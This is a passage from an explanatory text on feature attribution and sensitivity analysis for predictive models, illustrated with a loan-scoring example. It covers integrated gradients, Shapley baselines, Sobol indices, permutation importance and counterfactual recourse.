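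Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no weighted sum that describes the model well if it is highly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. They also note that the readable parts may not be able to express what the model responds to. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which a list of patches cannot express.

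### Integrated gradients: adding up slopes

Neural networks allow a method that takes less computation, because software can calculate how steeply the output rises or falls with each input. But the slope at the case being explained can be misleading. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. For someone with an input of 2, the slope is zero, even though the entire score comes from that input.

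Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by collecting slopes along the way from a baseline. The user supplies the network, the case x and a baseline x′. The program places points along the straight line between x′ and x, calculates every input's slope at each point, averages the slopes, and multiplies each average by the distance that the input has travelled:

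IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. The method gives one contribution per input, and the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The user chooses the baseline and the number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise checking the sum and adding points if it is inaccurate. By contrast, following a single Shapley order for an image with 10,000 pixels takes 10,000 runs of the network.

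The straight line is also a rule for sharing joint effects, and its result can differ from the Shapley value. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two limits, one based on income and one on the value of the house. A customer with an income limit of €100,000 and a house limit of €300,000 gets €100,000. Measured from zero, integrated gradients assigns all of it to income, because the income limit is the smaller one at every point on the line. The Shapley value assigns €50,000 to each, because neither limit produces a loan while the other is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the same example in abstract form and call the preference for one result "somewhat subjective".

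The rule version of Anna's case also shows the difference. Debt rises above 20 as soon as the line leaves the reference applicant, so the slope for missed payments is −60 along the whole line. Integrated gradients therefore gives −40 for income, −10 for debt and −60 for the missed payment, as in the plain version. The calculation also requires scores for people with half a missed payment, who do not exist.

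The method also fails when the score jumps suddenly. If the baseline's debt were 19 instead of 20, the line would cross the threshold a third of the way along, where the applicant has a third of a missed payment. The score would drop by 20 points there, but none of the slopes would include this drop. The contributions would add up to −95 instead of the real difference of −115. Measuring the slope at more points along the line would not fix this, so integrated gradients suits smooth models and not decision trees or rules with thresholds.

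Within those limits, the method has helped find faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and noticed that several atoms got identical contributions despite having different neighbours. This happened because the network's design was flawed and never fully combined information about the atoms with information about the bonds between them.

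### The baseline changes the answer

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture as the baseline for image networks, because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is close to zero. Data in tables, such as loan records, rarely have a neutral baseline like this, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026).

The next table gives Anna's Shapley values under the rule version, measured from three applicants whom the lender approves. Dora, the only one not introduced earlier, earns 50, spends 30% of it on debt and has never missed a payment.

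| Baseline | Baseline's score | Income | Debt | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 100 | −40 | −40 | −30 | −110 |
| Ben | 60 | 0 | −70 | 0 | −70 |
| Dora | 50 | −40 | +40 | −60 | −60 |
| Average of the three | 70 | −27 | −23 | −30 | −80 |

All four rows describe the same model and the same refusal. When the lender compares Anna with Ben, who has the same income and also missed a payment, her debt is the whole explanation. When the lender compares her with Dora, who owes more, her debt counts in her favour.

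SHAP usually averages over background data, as in the last row. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes this as more accurate than using one fixed baseline, and speeds it up for trees by grouping background cases that follow the same branches. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one odd reference case, but it can also hide disagreement. For Anna's debt, −40, −70 and +40 average to −23.

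*RelShap* (2026) reports that the choice of reference data has negligible impact as long as the data resemble those used to train the model. It also acknowledges that heavily skewed or manipulated reference data can seriously distort the contributions. So the contributions depend little on which random sample of applicants a lender uses, but a great deal on whether the sample comes from all applicants, approved applicants or applicants who barely passed.

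*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) proposes finding the main reasons for a refusal by comparing the refused applicant with people who got the loan. The lender picks approved applicants whose scores fall in a chosen band, calculates the refused applicant's Shapley values against each of them and averages the results. The inputs are sorted into six groups, so the lender can calculate exact values for each comparison by running the model on all 64 combinations of groups.

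According to the paper, the Shapley formula does not determine which approved applicants to use, and if the group "revolving credit" ranks highest, the applicant still doesn't know whether the problem is a high balance, a low limit or the share of the limit in use.

### Inputs that carry the same information

When inputs are related, using background data raises another question. Suppose a lender receives two yes/no inputs about regular pay, one from a payslip and one from a bank statement. They always agree, and half of all applicants have regular pay. The model ignores the bank statement and scores an applicant 1 if the payslip shows regular pay and 0 if it doesn't. How much did each input contribute to the score of an applicant with regular pay?

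The average score is 0.5, so the two inputs have to share the other 0.5. To calculate Shapley values, the analyst must say what the model's output is when only one input is known. There are two common ways of filling in the unknown one:

- The **interventional** version draws it from all reference cases, whatever the known input is.
- The **conditional** version draws it only from cases that match the known input.

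| What is known | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Payslip only | 1 | 1 |
| Bank statement only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Contribution of payslip** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Contribution of bank statement** | **0** | **0.25** |

In the conditional version, the bank statement gets half the credit because it reveals what the payslip contains. The example is adapted from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), who regard this result as a defect because they think an input the model never uses should get no credit for its output. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and used the interventional one only as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the correct one, and that attempts to improve it as an approximation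 make it worse.

Others see a good reason to credit the unused input. A lender's model might ignore ethnicity but use postcodes, which can be a proxy for it. The interventional version gives ethnicity exactly zero, which is true of the formula but misses any disadvantage that applicants of some ethnicities face through their postcodes. The conditional version can show that ethnicity carries information about the score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as a dispute over "indirect influence" and finds serious drawbacks on both sides.

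The interventional version runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a payslip that shows regular pay and a bank statement that doesn't. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary. The conditional version avoids these combinations, but the analyst must estimate how all the inputs depend on one another, which is difficult when there are many inputs.

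Suppose the lender retrains the model, and it now averages the payslip and the bank statement. Every real applicant gets the same score as before. The interventional contributions change from 0.5 and 0 to 0.25 each, because the model now uses both inputs. The conditional contributions stay at 0.25 each. Interventional contributions therefore better suit someone who wants to know what the formula uses, while conditional contributions better suit someone who wants to know which information goes with high scores.

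Tree SHAP can compute the interventional version or approximate the conditional one from the tree's own branches. The two disagree whenever inputs are correlated, so readers need to know which version a reported SHAP value uses. For tree models on tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the interventional version by default and discussing the conditional one where inputs are related by construction.

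### Contributions and causes in the world

The word "interventional" suggests cause and effect, which is correct in the narrow sense that changing an entry in the computer changes the output. Janzing and colleagues stress that this is the only causal claim their argument needs, and that it concerns the entries in the system, not the person they describe.

A factor's contribution can differ greatly from the effect of a real change in that factor. Anna's income contributes −40 points, and if the lender changed only the income entry from 40 to 50, her score would rise by 40 points to 30. But if Anna got a real pay rise of €10,000 and kept the same debts, her debt payments of €8,800 a year would fall from 22% of her income to 17.6%. The missed payment would then no longer count, and her score would rise by 122 points, from −10 to 112.

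Sarpong and Commey list claims from published work that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions. One is that raising a factor by one unit would change the prediction by that factor's contribution. Another is that a factor with a larger contribution matters more for the underlying phenomenon. A lender's model may have learned patterns that aren't causal, so even an accurate account of Anna's score can't show that a higher income would make her more reliable.

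Some researchers have built causal assumptions into the method. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) calculates what would happen if someone set a factor and its consequences followed, so income would also get credit for its effect on the debt share. The analyst has to supply the causal knowledge. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) requires only a partial ordering of which factors can affect which, since analysts often know that much. Confusingly, it reserves the word "interventional" for this causal version and calls the simpler one "marginal". It doesn't treat any version as the right one in general.

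### What to report with a contribution

Anna's missed payment has so far contributed −30, −48 or −60, depending on the method, even though the model and baseline were the same. Sarpong and Commey's survey traces such differences to five choices: the meaning of "absent", the baseline, the path from the baseline to the case, which altered cases count as nearby and, for methods that pass credit backwards through a neural network layer by layer, the rule that keeps the total constant. In their view, a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only if both methods make the same choices.

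They propose a checklist of ten items that anyone who publishes contributions should state. It is a proposal and not an agreed standard. For Anna's Shapley values, the lender would report the following:

| Item | Report for Anna |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Rule version; the score |
| Factors and display | Income, debt share and missed payments; signed points |
| Baseline | Reference applicant: 50, 20, 0 |
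| Meaning of "absent" | The baseline's value replaces Anna's |
| Path or sampling | All six orders |
| Axioms | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy, additivity |
| Approximation | None |
| Sanity check | Whether the contributions change when random coefficients replace the real ones |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each |
| Known weaknesses | Income and debt share are related, so some mixed cases are unrealistic |

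Sarpong and Commey fill in the list for a boosted-tree model that estimates the probability of default from 14 inputs. They specify the interventional version, 1,000 reference cases from the training data and an exact calculation. Under weaknesses, they note that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and that the method gives too little credit to the joint effect of the two. The whole report fits in one paragraph, so length is not a good reason to leave it out.

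The first item is easy to overlook because the output seems obvious. Suppose the lender explained the decision instead of the score, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The reference applicant would be approved with any one or two of Anna's values but refused with all three. Each factor then contributes −1/3 to the decision.

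## Measuring how the output moves when an input changes

Sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when an input changes by a stated amount. It is simpler than attribution, which divides up the gap between the outputs for a case and a baseline. Anyone who can run the model can measure sensitivity by comparing two outputs, without having to divide joint effects among the inputs. But the result still depends heavily on the starting point and the change the analyst tries.

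### Small changes and slopes

The most basic measure is the one-at-a-time change, in which the analyst changes one input, keeps the others fixed, reruns the model and subtracts the old output from the new one. The result is meaningless unless the analyst also gives the size and direction of the change to the input.

A derivative can be used without choosing how much to change the input. It is the slope of the output at one point, or the change in output per unit of input for a vanishingly small step. In the rule version of the lender's model, Anna's slope for debt is −5, so each percentage point less debt should add 5 points to her score.

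| Anna's debt changes from 22 to | 24 | 21 | 20 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change predicted from the slope | −10 | +5 | +10 | +15 |
| Real change in score | −10 | +5 | +70 | +75 |

The prediction is exact until debt falls to 20, where the lender stops counting her missed payment. The slope at 22 doesn't reflect that change, so anyone who relied on it would tell Anna that paying off a little debt takes her from −10 to 0, when it takes her to 60.

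The slope can also make a case look safer than it is, because it misses nearby jumps. Ben has a missed payment and a debt of exactly 20, and his score is 60. If his debt rose to 20.1, his score would be −0.5 and the lender would refuse him. Some researchers propose, as a condition of fairness, a limit on how steeply the output may change, which would rule out such a jump. Decision trees are an extreme case. Their output consists entirely of flat stretches and jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, even for a factor that decides the case.

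In smooth models the slope exists everywhere but varies. This is why, in the logistic regression described earlier, a missed payment lowers the chance of repayment more for some applicants than for others. If an input has the coefficient b, the slope of the probability p is b × p × (1 − p), which is steepest when p is 50%.

Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* examines a deployed system that scores nearly half of France's population each year to select benefit recipients for investigation. A trait always has the same effect on the raw score, but its effect on the final risk score depends on how high that score already is. The journalists therefore used raw scores to compare traits, and risk scores to show how far a trait moves someone towards the threshold for an investigation.

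Elasticity removes the units. It is the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input:

elasticity = slope × input / output

For the reference applicant, the elasticity is 4 × 50 / 100 = 2 for income and −5 × 20 / 100 = −1 for debt, so a 1% higher income raises the score by 2%. Elasticity works for quantities with a meaningful zero, such as prices or probabilities, but it works badly for the lender's score. Anna's elasticity for debt is −5 × 22 / (−10) = +11, which would normally mean that more debt would help her, but the sign is positive only because her score is negative. Ben's score is 0 in the plain version, so his elasticity is undefined.

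### Curves over an input's whole range

The obvious remedy for a misleading slope is to try every value. An individual conditional expectation curve, or ICE curve, shows one person's output as one input moves through its range while the others stay fixed. A partial dependence curve is the average of these curves over many people:

PD(x) = (1/N) × Σ f(x, other inputs of case i)

The next table does this for debt in the rule version, using the four applicants introduced so far. Anna and Ben share a curve because both earn 40 and have one missed payment. The reference applicant and Dora share another because both earn 50 and have never missed a payment.

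| Debt share | 10 | 20 | 22 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 110 | 60 | −10 | −50 |
| Reference applicant and Dora | 150 | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Partial dependence | 130 | 80 | 40 | 0 |

Anna's curve shows the jump that her slope did not. Between 20 and 22, the average falls by 40 points, but no applicant loses 40. Two lose 70 points and two lose 10.

An average can hide an effect completely. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated 1,000 cases and fitted a boosted-tree model to them. In about half the cases, the outcome rose by 5 for each unit of a factor, and in the rest it fell by 5. The model's partial dependence curve was almost flat, as if the factor had no influence, while the curves for individual cases clearly rose or fell. In a model of Boston house prices, too, the age of the homes in a neighbourhood hardly mattered on average,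 but predicted prices rose with age where homes had many rooms and fell where they had few.

Both kinds of curve combine a chosen value with other inputs taken from real people, and the combination may be unlike any real person. One alternative is to average the outputs of the people who have each value, but this mixes the factor's effect with the effects of other factors that vary with it. Suppose applicants who earn 10 more also have, on average, debt shares 4 points lower and the same number of missed payments. Their plain scores will be 60 points higher on average, but only 40 of those points come from income. The other 20 come from their lower debt shares.

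Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects to avoid both problems:

1. Divide the input's range into short intervals.
2. For each interval, take only the cases that lie in it.
3. Run the model on each of these cases twice, with the input at the lower and then the upper end of the interval, and average the differences.
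4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one of interest.

Every altered case stays close to a real one, and subtracting the two outputs for the same person cancels out that person's other factors. For the plain version, this method correctly gives 40 points for an income of 50 instead of 40.

In Apley's test, two inputs were almost equal in each of 200 cases, and the outcome was the first input plus the square of the second. Apley fitted a large decision tree to these data. The new method, accumulated local effects, came close to the true line for the first input and the true curve for the second. Partial dependence was far off because it relied on the tree's outputs for combinations of inputs that had never occurred. It also takes 25 times as many model runs as the new method when a curve has 50 points.

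Accumulated local effects are averages, so they would also blur the difference between Anna and Dora. Apley warns against reading a single factor's curve on its own when factors interact strongly.

### Importance across all applicants

A regulator or a bank's risk department may want one number per factor for the whole population. The most common measure is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, models that average many decision trees. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each applicant gets somebody else's income, for example, and records how much worse the model's predictions become:

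importance of factor j = average error with column j shuffled − average error with the real data

Shuffling a factor's values and measuring the change in accuracy requires the true outcomes, such as who repaid a loan. This measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the factor, which can differ from how much the factor moves the output. If a model relies heavily on an irrelevant factor, shuffling it changes many scores but may barely change the number of mistakes.

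Morris screening, named after the statistician Max Morris, needs no data on actual outcomes and few model runs. The program picks a random starting case, changes each input in turn by a fixed step, and records the change in output per step. It repeats this from other starting points, then reports the average size of each input's effects and how much they vary. In the plain version, a missed payment always lowers the score by 60 points, so the variation is zero. In the rule version, if half the starting points have a debt above 20, the effect is 60 points half the time and 0 otherwise, which gives an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 30. This variation shows that the input interacts with another input or has a nonlinear effect, but it doesn't show which.

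Morris's method takes 210 runs for ten starting points and 20 inputs, so analysts often use it to discard unimportant inputs before an analysis that needs more runs. *What parameters really matter?*, a study of pesticide risk models, does this and then examines four inputs in detail. Other global measures average slopes over the input space, as *Global Activity Scores* (2025) describes. They would miss the jump in the rule version because the slope for debt is −5 on both sides of it, whereas Morris's larger steps can cross it.

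### Shares of the variance

The fullest of the standard measures, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divides up the variance of the output. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, or the standard deviation squared. Suppose that among the lender's applicants, income has a standard deviation of 10, debt share one of 6 and missed payments one of 0.5, and that the three are independent, so knowing one reveals nothing about the others. In the plain version, the variances simply add up:

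- Income: 4² × 10² = 1,600, or 47% of the total
- Debt: 5² × 6² = 900, or 26%
- Missed payments: 60² × 0.5² = 900, or 26%

Income matters most across the applicants, but in Anna's case the missed payment matters more, contributing −60 points to income's −40. These shares apply to one population. With the wider spreads used earlier to standardise the coefficients (15, 8 and 0.5), income would account for 59% and missed payments for 15%, even with the same formula and payment records.

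When factors interact, each needs two figures. The first-order index is the share of the variance that a factor explains by itself. The total index adds its part in all interactions:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

To calculate Sᵢ, the analyst fixes factor i at each of its values, averages the output over everything else, and measures how much those averages vary. To calculate Tᵢ, the analyst fixes everything except factor i and measures how much variance remains, on average.

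The rule version is easy to work out if half the applicants have a debt share of 14 and half of 26, and half have missed one payment. These values give the same standard deviations as before. The variance of the score is now 4,075. A missed payment lowers the score by 60 points at the higher debt share and by nothing at the lower, so by 30 on average. This gives a variance of 15² = 225 and a first-order index of 5.5%. With the other inputs fixed, the variance from missed payments is 900 at the higher debt share and 0 at the lower. The average is 450, so the total index is 11%.

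| Factor | Plain version, both indices | Rule version, first-order | Rule version, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 47.1% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Debt | 26.5% | 49.7% | 55.2% |
| Missed payments | 26.5% | 5.5% | 11.0% |
| Sum | 100% | 94.5% | 105.5% |

Adding one condition makes debt the most important factor and cuts missed payments' share by more than half. The first-order indices now sum to 94.5%, and the remaining 5.5% belongs to the interaction. The total indices sum to 105.5% because they count the interaction once for each factor. Total indices sum to exactly 100% only if the model is purely additive (*Sensitivity analysis-guided model reduction of a mathematical model of pembrolizumab therapy*, 2025).

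The shortfall can be much larger in practice. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports first-order indices for language models that decide on university applicants. For one model, Llama 3.1-8B, the indices of grades, recommendation letters, extracurricular activities and university add up to only 0.51, so nearly half of the variation must come from interactions or other factors.

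For a black box, a program estimates the indices by sampling. It draws two tables of N random cases. Then, for each input, it copies the first table and replaces that input's column with the one from the second. With k inputs, this takes N × (k + 2) model runs. To estimate an input's part of the variance, including interactions, the program takes half the average squared difference between the model's outputs on the first table and on the copy with that input's column replaced. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) proved in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that permutation importance is exactly twice this amount if the model predicts perfectly, errors are squared and inputs are independent. In the plain version, permutation importance would be 3,200 for income and 1,800 for each of the others.

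Variance shares describe whichever output the analyst picks, which may not be the decision. *A Bayesian conditional probability simulation framework for pre-hospital stroke transport decisions* (Çalışır, 2026) compares taking a stroke patient to the nearest hospital, taking them straight to a specialist centre, and sending a mobile stroke unit to them. The probability that a large blood vessel was blocked had a first-order index of 0.84 to 0.93 for the patient's chance of recovery. A blocked vessel makes recovery less likely wherever the ambulance goes, so the high index doesn't show that this probability matters as much for choosing between the options.

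### Twenty-nine formulas for the weight of a fetus

Doctors estimate a fetus's weight from ultrasound measurements, and the estimate influences decisions about delivery. *Partial dependence of ultrasonically estimated fetal weight on biometric parameters* (Bitsouni, Gialelis and Tsilidis, 2025) applied Sobol's method to 29 established formulas, each of which uses two or more of four measurements: head width, head circumference, abdominal circumference and thigh bone length. For every week of pregnancy, the researchers sampled each measurement evenly between its 10th and 90th percentiles, using ranges from 26 published data sets and a sample size of a million.

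Abdominal circumference was usually the most influential measurement, especially late in pregnancy. But in about two-thirds of the formulas, at least two measurements switched ranks as the pregnancy went on, so a ranking that doesn't specify the week would often be wrong.

The results for one formula in week 38 can be compared with the effects of changing one measurement at a time. The formula estimates a weight of 2,991 grams for a fetus with median measurements. The table shows how that estimate changes when one measurement rises to its 90th percentile.

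| Measurement | Increase in estimated weight | First-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal circumference | 12.9% | 0.82 |
| Thigh bone length | 4.4% | 0.105 |
| Head circumference | 3.8% | 0.076 |

Both methods rank the inputs in the same order, but the gaps between the inputs are very different. The abdomen moves the estimate about three times as far as the thigh bone, yet its index is nearly eight times as large, because variance squares the differences. An index of 0.82 therefore does not mean that the abdomen supplies 82% of the weight.

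All the interaction indices were below 0.01, even though some formulas multiply measurements. Bitsouni and colleagues suggest that the measurements' ranges may explain this. Within a narrow range, a product behaves almost like a sum, so a small interaction index can be due to the range as much as the formula.

The researchers also conclude that many formulas contain more measurements than they need, since about 45% have at least one measurement with an index below 0.3. This is weak evidence because first-order indices can't add up to more than 1, so in any given week a formula with four measurements must have at least one at 0.25 or lower. Their practical advice is more convincing. The head is often hard to measure late in pregnancy, when it may have moved into the pelvis, and the indices show which formulas depend on it least. The indices don't measure accuracy, which requires comparing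 the formulas' estimates with real birth weights.

### Cases that could not exist

Sampling each measurement separately also produces combinations that are probably rare in real fetuses, such as a very large head with a very small abdomen. This may do little harm with a short formula, but it can ruin the result for a model fitted to data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a data set that also records sex makes the model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

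Hooker and Mentch tested how correlation between factors affects rankings made by shuffling each factor's values. They used simulated data with ten factors and known coefficients, in which two of the factors had a correlation of 0.9. For random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked these two above three others with the same coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient. The ranking was correct when all the factors were independent. The models had learned the pattern well where there were data, but shuffling one of the correlated factors created cases far from any data, where a tree can only reuse the values of distant examples. For linear models, the ranking was correct in both situations, because a straight line continues in the same way outside the data.

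A formula with interactions can give badly wrong predictions for unrealistic combinations of inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted one to Boston house prices, measured in thousands of dollars. Shuffling made the share of land zoned for large plots appear to be the most important factor, with a value of about 220. When they allowed only realistic combinations, its importance fell to 0.72. SHAP, which also runs the model on mixed cases, was also affected. For a house that the model valued at 6, SHAP gave the property tax rate a contribution of 448, and one of the mixed cases behind that figure had a predicted price of around −1,000. A random forest fitted to the same data was much less affected.

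The usual fix is to shuffle only the part of a factor that the other factors can't predict. This keeps the cases realistic, but it measures only the information that no other factor carries. In the ten-factor simulation, the true importance of each correlated factor under this definition falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, even though their coefficients stay the same. Two near-duplicate factors can therefore both look unimportant even if the model relies heavily on them.

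Hooker and Mentch also recommend retraining the model without a factor. This shows whether a lender could do without that factor, but the retrained model is no longer the one that refused the applicant. Measures that ignore the links between inputs differ from measures that respect them in the same way that interventional Shapley values differ from conditional ones. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that the two kinds of measure often give drastically different results when inputs are highly correlated. An analyst who accepts some odd cases should check that the model's predictions for them are sensible. An easy way to do this is to plot the predictions for the altered cases, as Borgonovo and colleagues do, which can reveal errors such as a negative house price.

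### Changing the entry and changing the fact

Altering an input, however realistic the new value, changes only an entry in the computer, whereas a change in the applicant's life may alter several entries together. A causal diagram shows which ones. Each arrow in the diagram below means that changing the item at its start changes the item it points to.

```
Job loss ──> Missed payments ────────┐
    │                                v
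    └──────> Income ──────────────> Score
               │                     ^
               v                     │
Debts ─────> Debt share ─────────────┘
```

Editing only Anna's income entry raises her score by 4 points per extra thousand euros. A real pay rise would also lower her debt share, because the same debts would be a smaller part of her income. Her debt payments are €8,800 a year, so at her present income each extra thousand euros lowers her debt share by about 0.55 percentage points. Each percentage point lower adds 5 points to her score, so the total effect is about 4 + 5 × 0.55 = 6.75 points per thousand euros.

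The 122-point gain from the €10,000 pay rise considered earlier now consists of 40 points directly from income, 22 from the lower debt share and 60 because the missed payment stops counting.

The arrows also have a direction. If Anna lost her job, her income would fall, her debt share would rise, and she might miss further payments, but if the lender added a missed payment to her file, her income would stay the same. Data on past applicants show that low incomes and missed payments go together but can't show which arrows produce the pattern, so someone has to draw the diagram from other knowledge. Sarpong and Commey observe that people who publish attributions rarely state the assumptions needed to read them causally, and that those assumptions hold even more rarely.

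*Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), by two staff members of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, covers American student loan borrowers who first fell at least 90 days behind between 2016 and 2019. Their credit scores dropped by an average of 87 points if they had started below 620, and by 171 if they had started at 760 or above. These drops may not equal the weight of the late payment in the scoring formula, because other inputs may have changed at the same time. For example, someone who stops paying a student loan after losing a job may also run up credit card debt in the same months.

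In 2020, the government's pandemic relief marked all delinquent federal student loans that were not yet in default as current, without requiring borrowers to pay what they owed. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2020, the median credit score of borrowers who had been behind rose from 501 to 575. Other things changed that year too, so the relabelling may not account for all 74 points, but a lender would have been wrong to take the higher score as proof that these borrowers had caught up with their payments.

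## The smallest change that would reverse a decision

Sensitivity measures start with a change to the inputs and show what happens to the output. A counterfactual explanation works in the other direction. It starts with a different decision and states a change to the inputs that would have led to it. Under the rule version of the lender's model, Anna scores −10, and any one of these changes would have got her the loan:

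- an income of €42,500 instead of €40,000 (score 0)
- a debt share of 20% instead of 22% (score 60)
- no missed payment (score 50)

The same three changes would reverse the refusal under the plain version, where Anna's contributions are a poor guide to what to do. Measured from the reference applicant, the missed payment contributes −60 points, income −40 and debt −10. She is 10 points short, and cutting her debt share by two percentage points would gain exactly 10, although debt's small contribution might lead her to think it hardly matters. The missed payment contributes the most, but it is the one factor she can't change, unless the lender recorded it by mistake.

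### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The ideal explanation changes the inputs as little as possible, so finding it is an optimisation problem:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, x′ is an altered one, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalizes missing the desired output, d(x, x′) penalizes moving away from the real case, and λ sets the balance between them. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

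The search is much like training a model, except that the program adjusts the case instead of the model. It can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternatives.

Counterfactual explanations have attracted lawyers as well as programmers because they don't require the applicant to understand the model or the lender to publish it. The EU's highest court has since suggested that companies could disclose which changes would reverse a decision.

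### How the distance measure decides the answer

How near an approval is depends on how many euros of income count as much as one percentage point of debt. The next table shows the distance of Anna's three changes under different measures. The last two rows divide each change by the factor's standard deviation. One uses the standard deviations from earlier (15, 8 and 0.5), and the other assumes a town where incomes have a standard deviation of only 5.

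| Measure | Income +2.5 | Debt −2 | Missed payments −1 | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | Missed payment |
| Standard deviations | 0.17 | 0.25 | 2 | Income |
| Standard deviations, similar incomes | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | Debt |

The lender could truthfully give Anna any of the three answers as the smallest change.

The result also depends on how the program combines changes. Squaring them before adding them up favours small changes to several inputs. With the standard deviations in the second row, and missed payments kept to whole numbers, the nearest approval would then be €1,730 more income and a debt share 0.6 percentage points lower. Adding the changes without squaring them favours one larger change, in this case €2,500 more income.

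Wachter and colleagues recommend adding the changes without squaring them, because people understand a single change more easily. They divide each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from the median and is hardly affected by a few extreme cases. The lender can't do this when the median absolute deviation is zero, as it is for missed payments if more than half of all applicants have never missed one.

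The smallest change can depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for the smallest changes that would give a student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Using raw squared distances, the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4, although American averages normally stop at around 4. Using the researchers' recommended measure, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score rose to 34.9.

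For both black students in the example, the change included becoming white, which showed that the model used race. But an explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it gives only one of the ways to get a different result.

### Changes that a person could make

The smallest change that would reverse a rejection is useless if the person can't make it, for example if they would have to be younger. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists further requirements that researchers have added. The change should be within the person's power, involve few factors and produce a realistic case. It should still work if the model changes slightly, and the person should ideally have several different options.

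One way to impose these requirements is to add more penalties to the search. Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025), in *GradCFA*, do this for neural networks. Their program looks for a set of alternatives that minimises a sum of this form:

missed target + a × distance + b × number of inputs changed + c × distance from real cases + e × (1 − diversity)

The user sets the weights a, b, c and e. The distance from real cases is the average distance to the most similar people in the data, and diversity is how much the alternatives differ from one another. The user can also limit an input's range, let it move in only one direction (age can only increase), or hold it fixed, as Anna's lender would do with her missed payment.

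A penalty only makes an unrealistic answer less likely. Vidal and Ferry therefore favour exact solvers, which treat the requirements as strict limits and can prove that no smaller change would work. They warn that searches following the model's slopes can greatly overshoot the necessary change or miss a solution that exists. But exact solvers need a lot of computing time for large models.

Satisfying one requirement often makes another harder to meet. In *RecourseBench* (2026), Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues compared 27 methods and found no best one. The next table shows their results for four methods, tested on up to 50 applicants refused by a neural network that predicts loan defaults from 20 inputs. CFVAE uses a second network that has learned what realistic cases look like. ROAR, from *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), looks for changes that will still reverse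 the decision after the model is updated.

| Method | Reversed the decision | Inputs changed | Distance from applicant | Distance from real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| CoGS | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| CFVAE | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 |
| ROAR | 100% | 20 | 1.58 | 1.24 |

The original method proposed the smallest changes but failed for 30% of applicants. CFVAE's cases were very realistic but differed greatly from the applicants. ROAR had a perfect success rate, but nobody could follow its advice because it changed all 20 inputs, apparently including sex and age group, which the benchmark lists as unchangeable.

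### Counting the knock-on effects

Recourse is a change that the affected person could actually make to get a different decision. It differs from a counterfactual explanation partly because a real action can alter several inputs. Anna's €2,500 figure holds only if her debt share stays at 22%. A pay rise would lower that share, so she needs only about €1,500 more. At an income of €41,504, her debt share would be 21.2% and her score would just reach 0.

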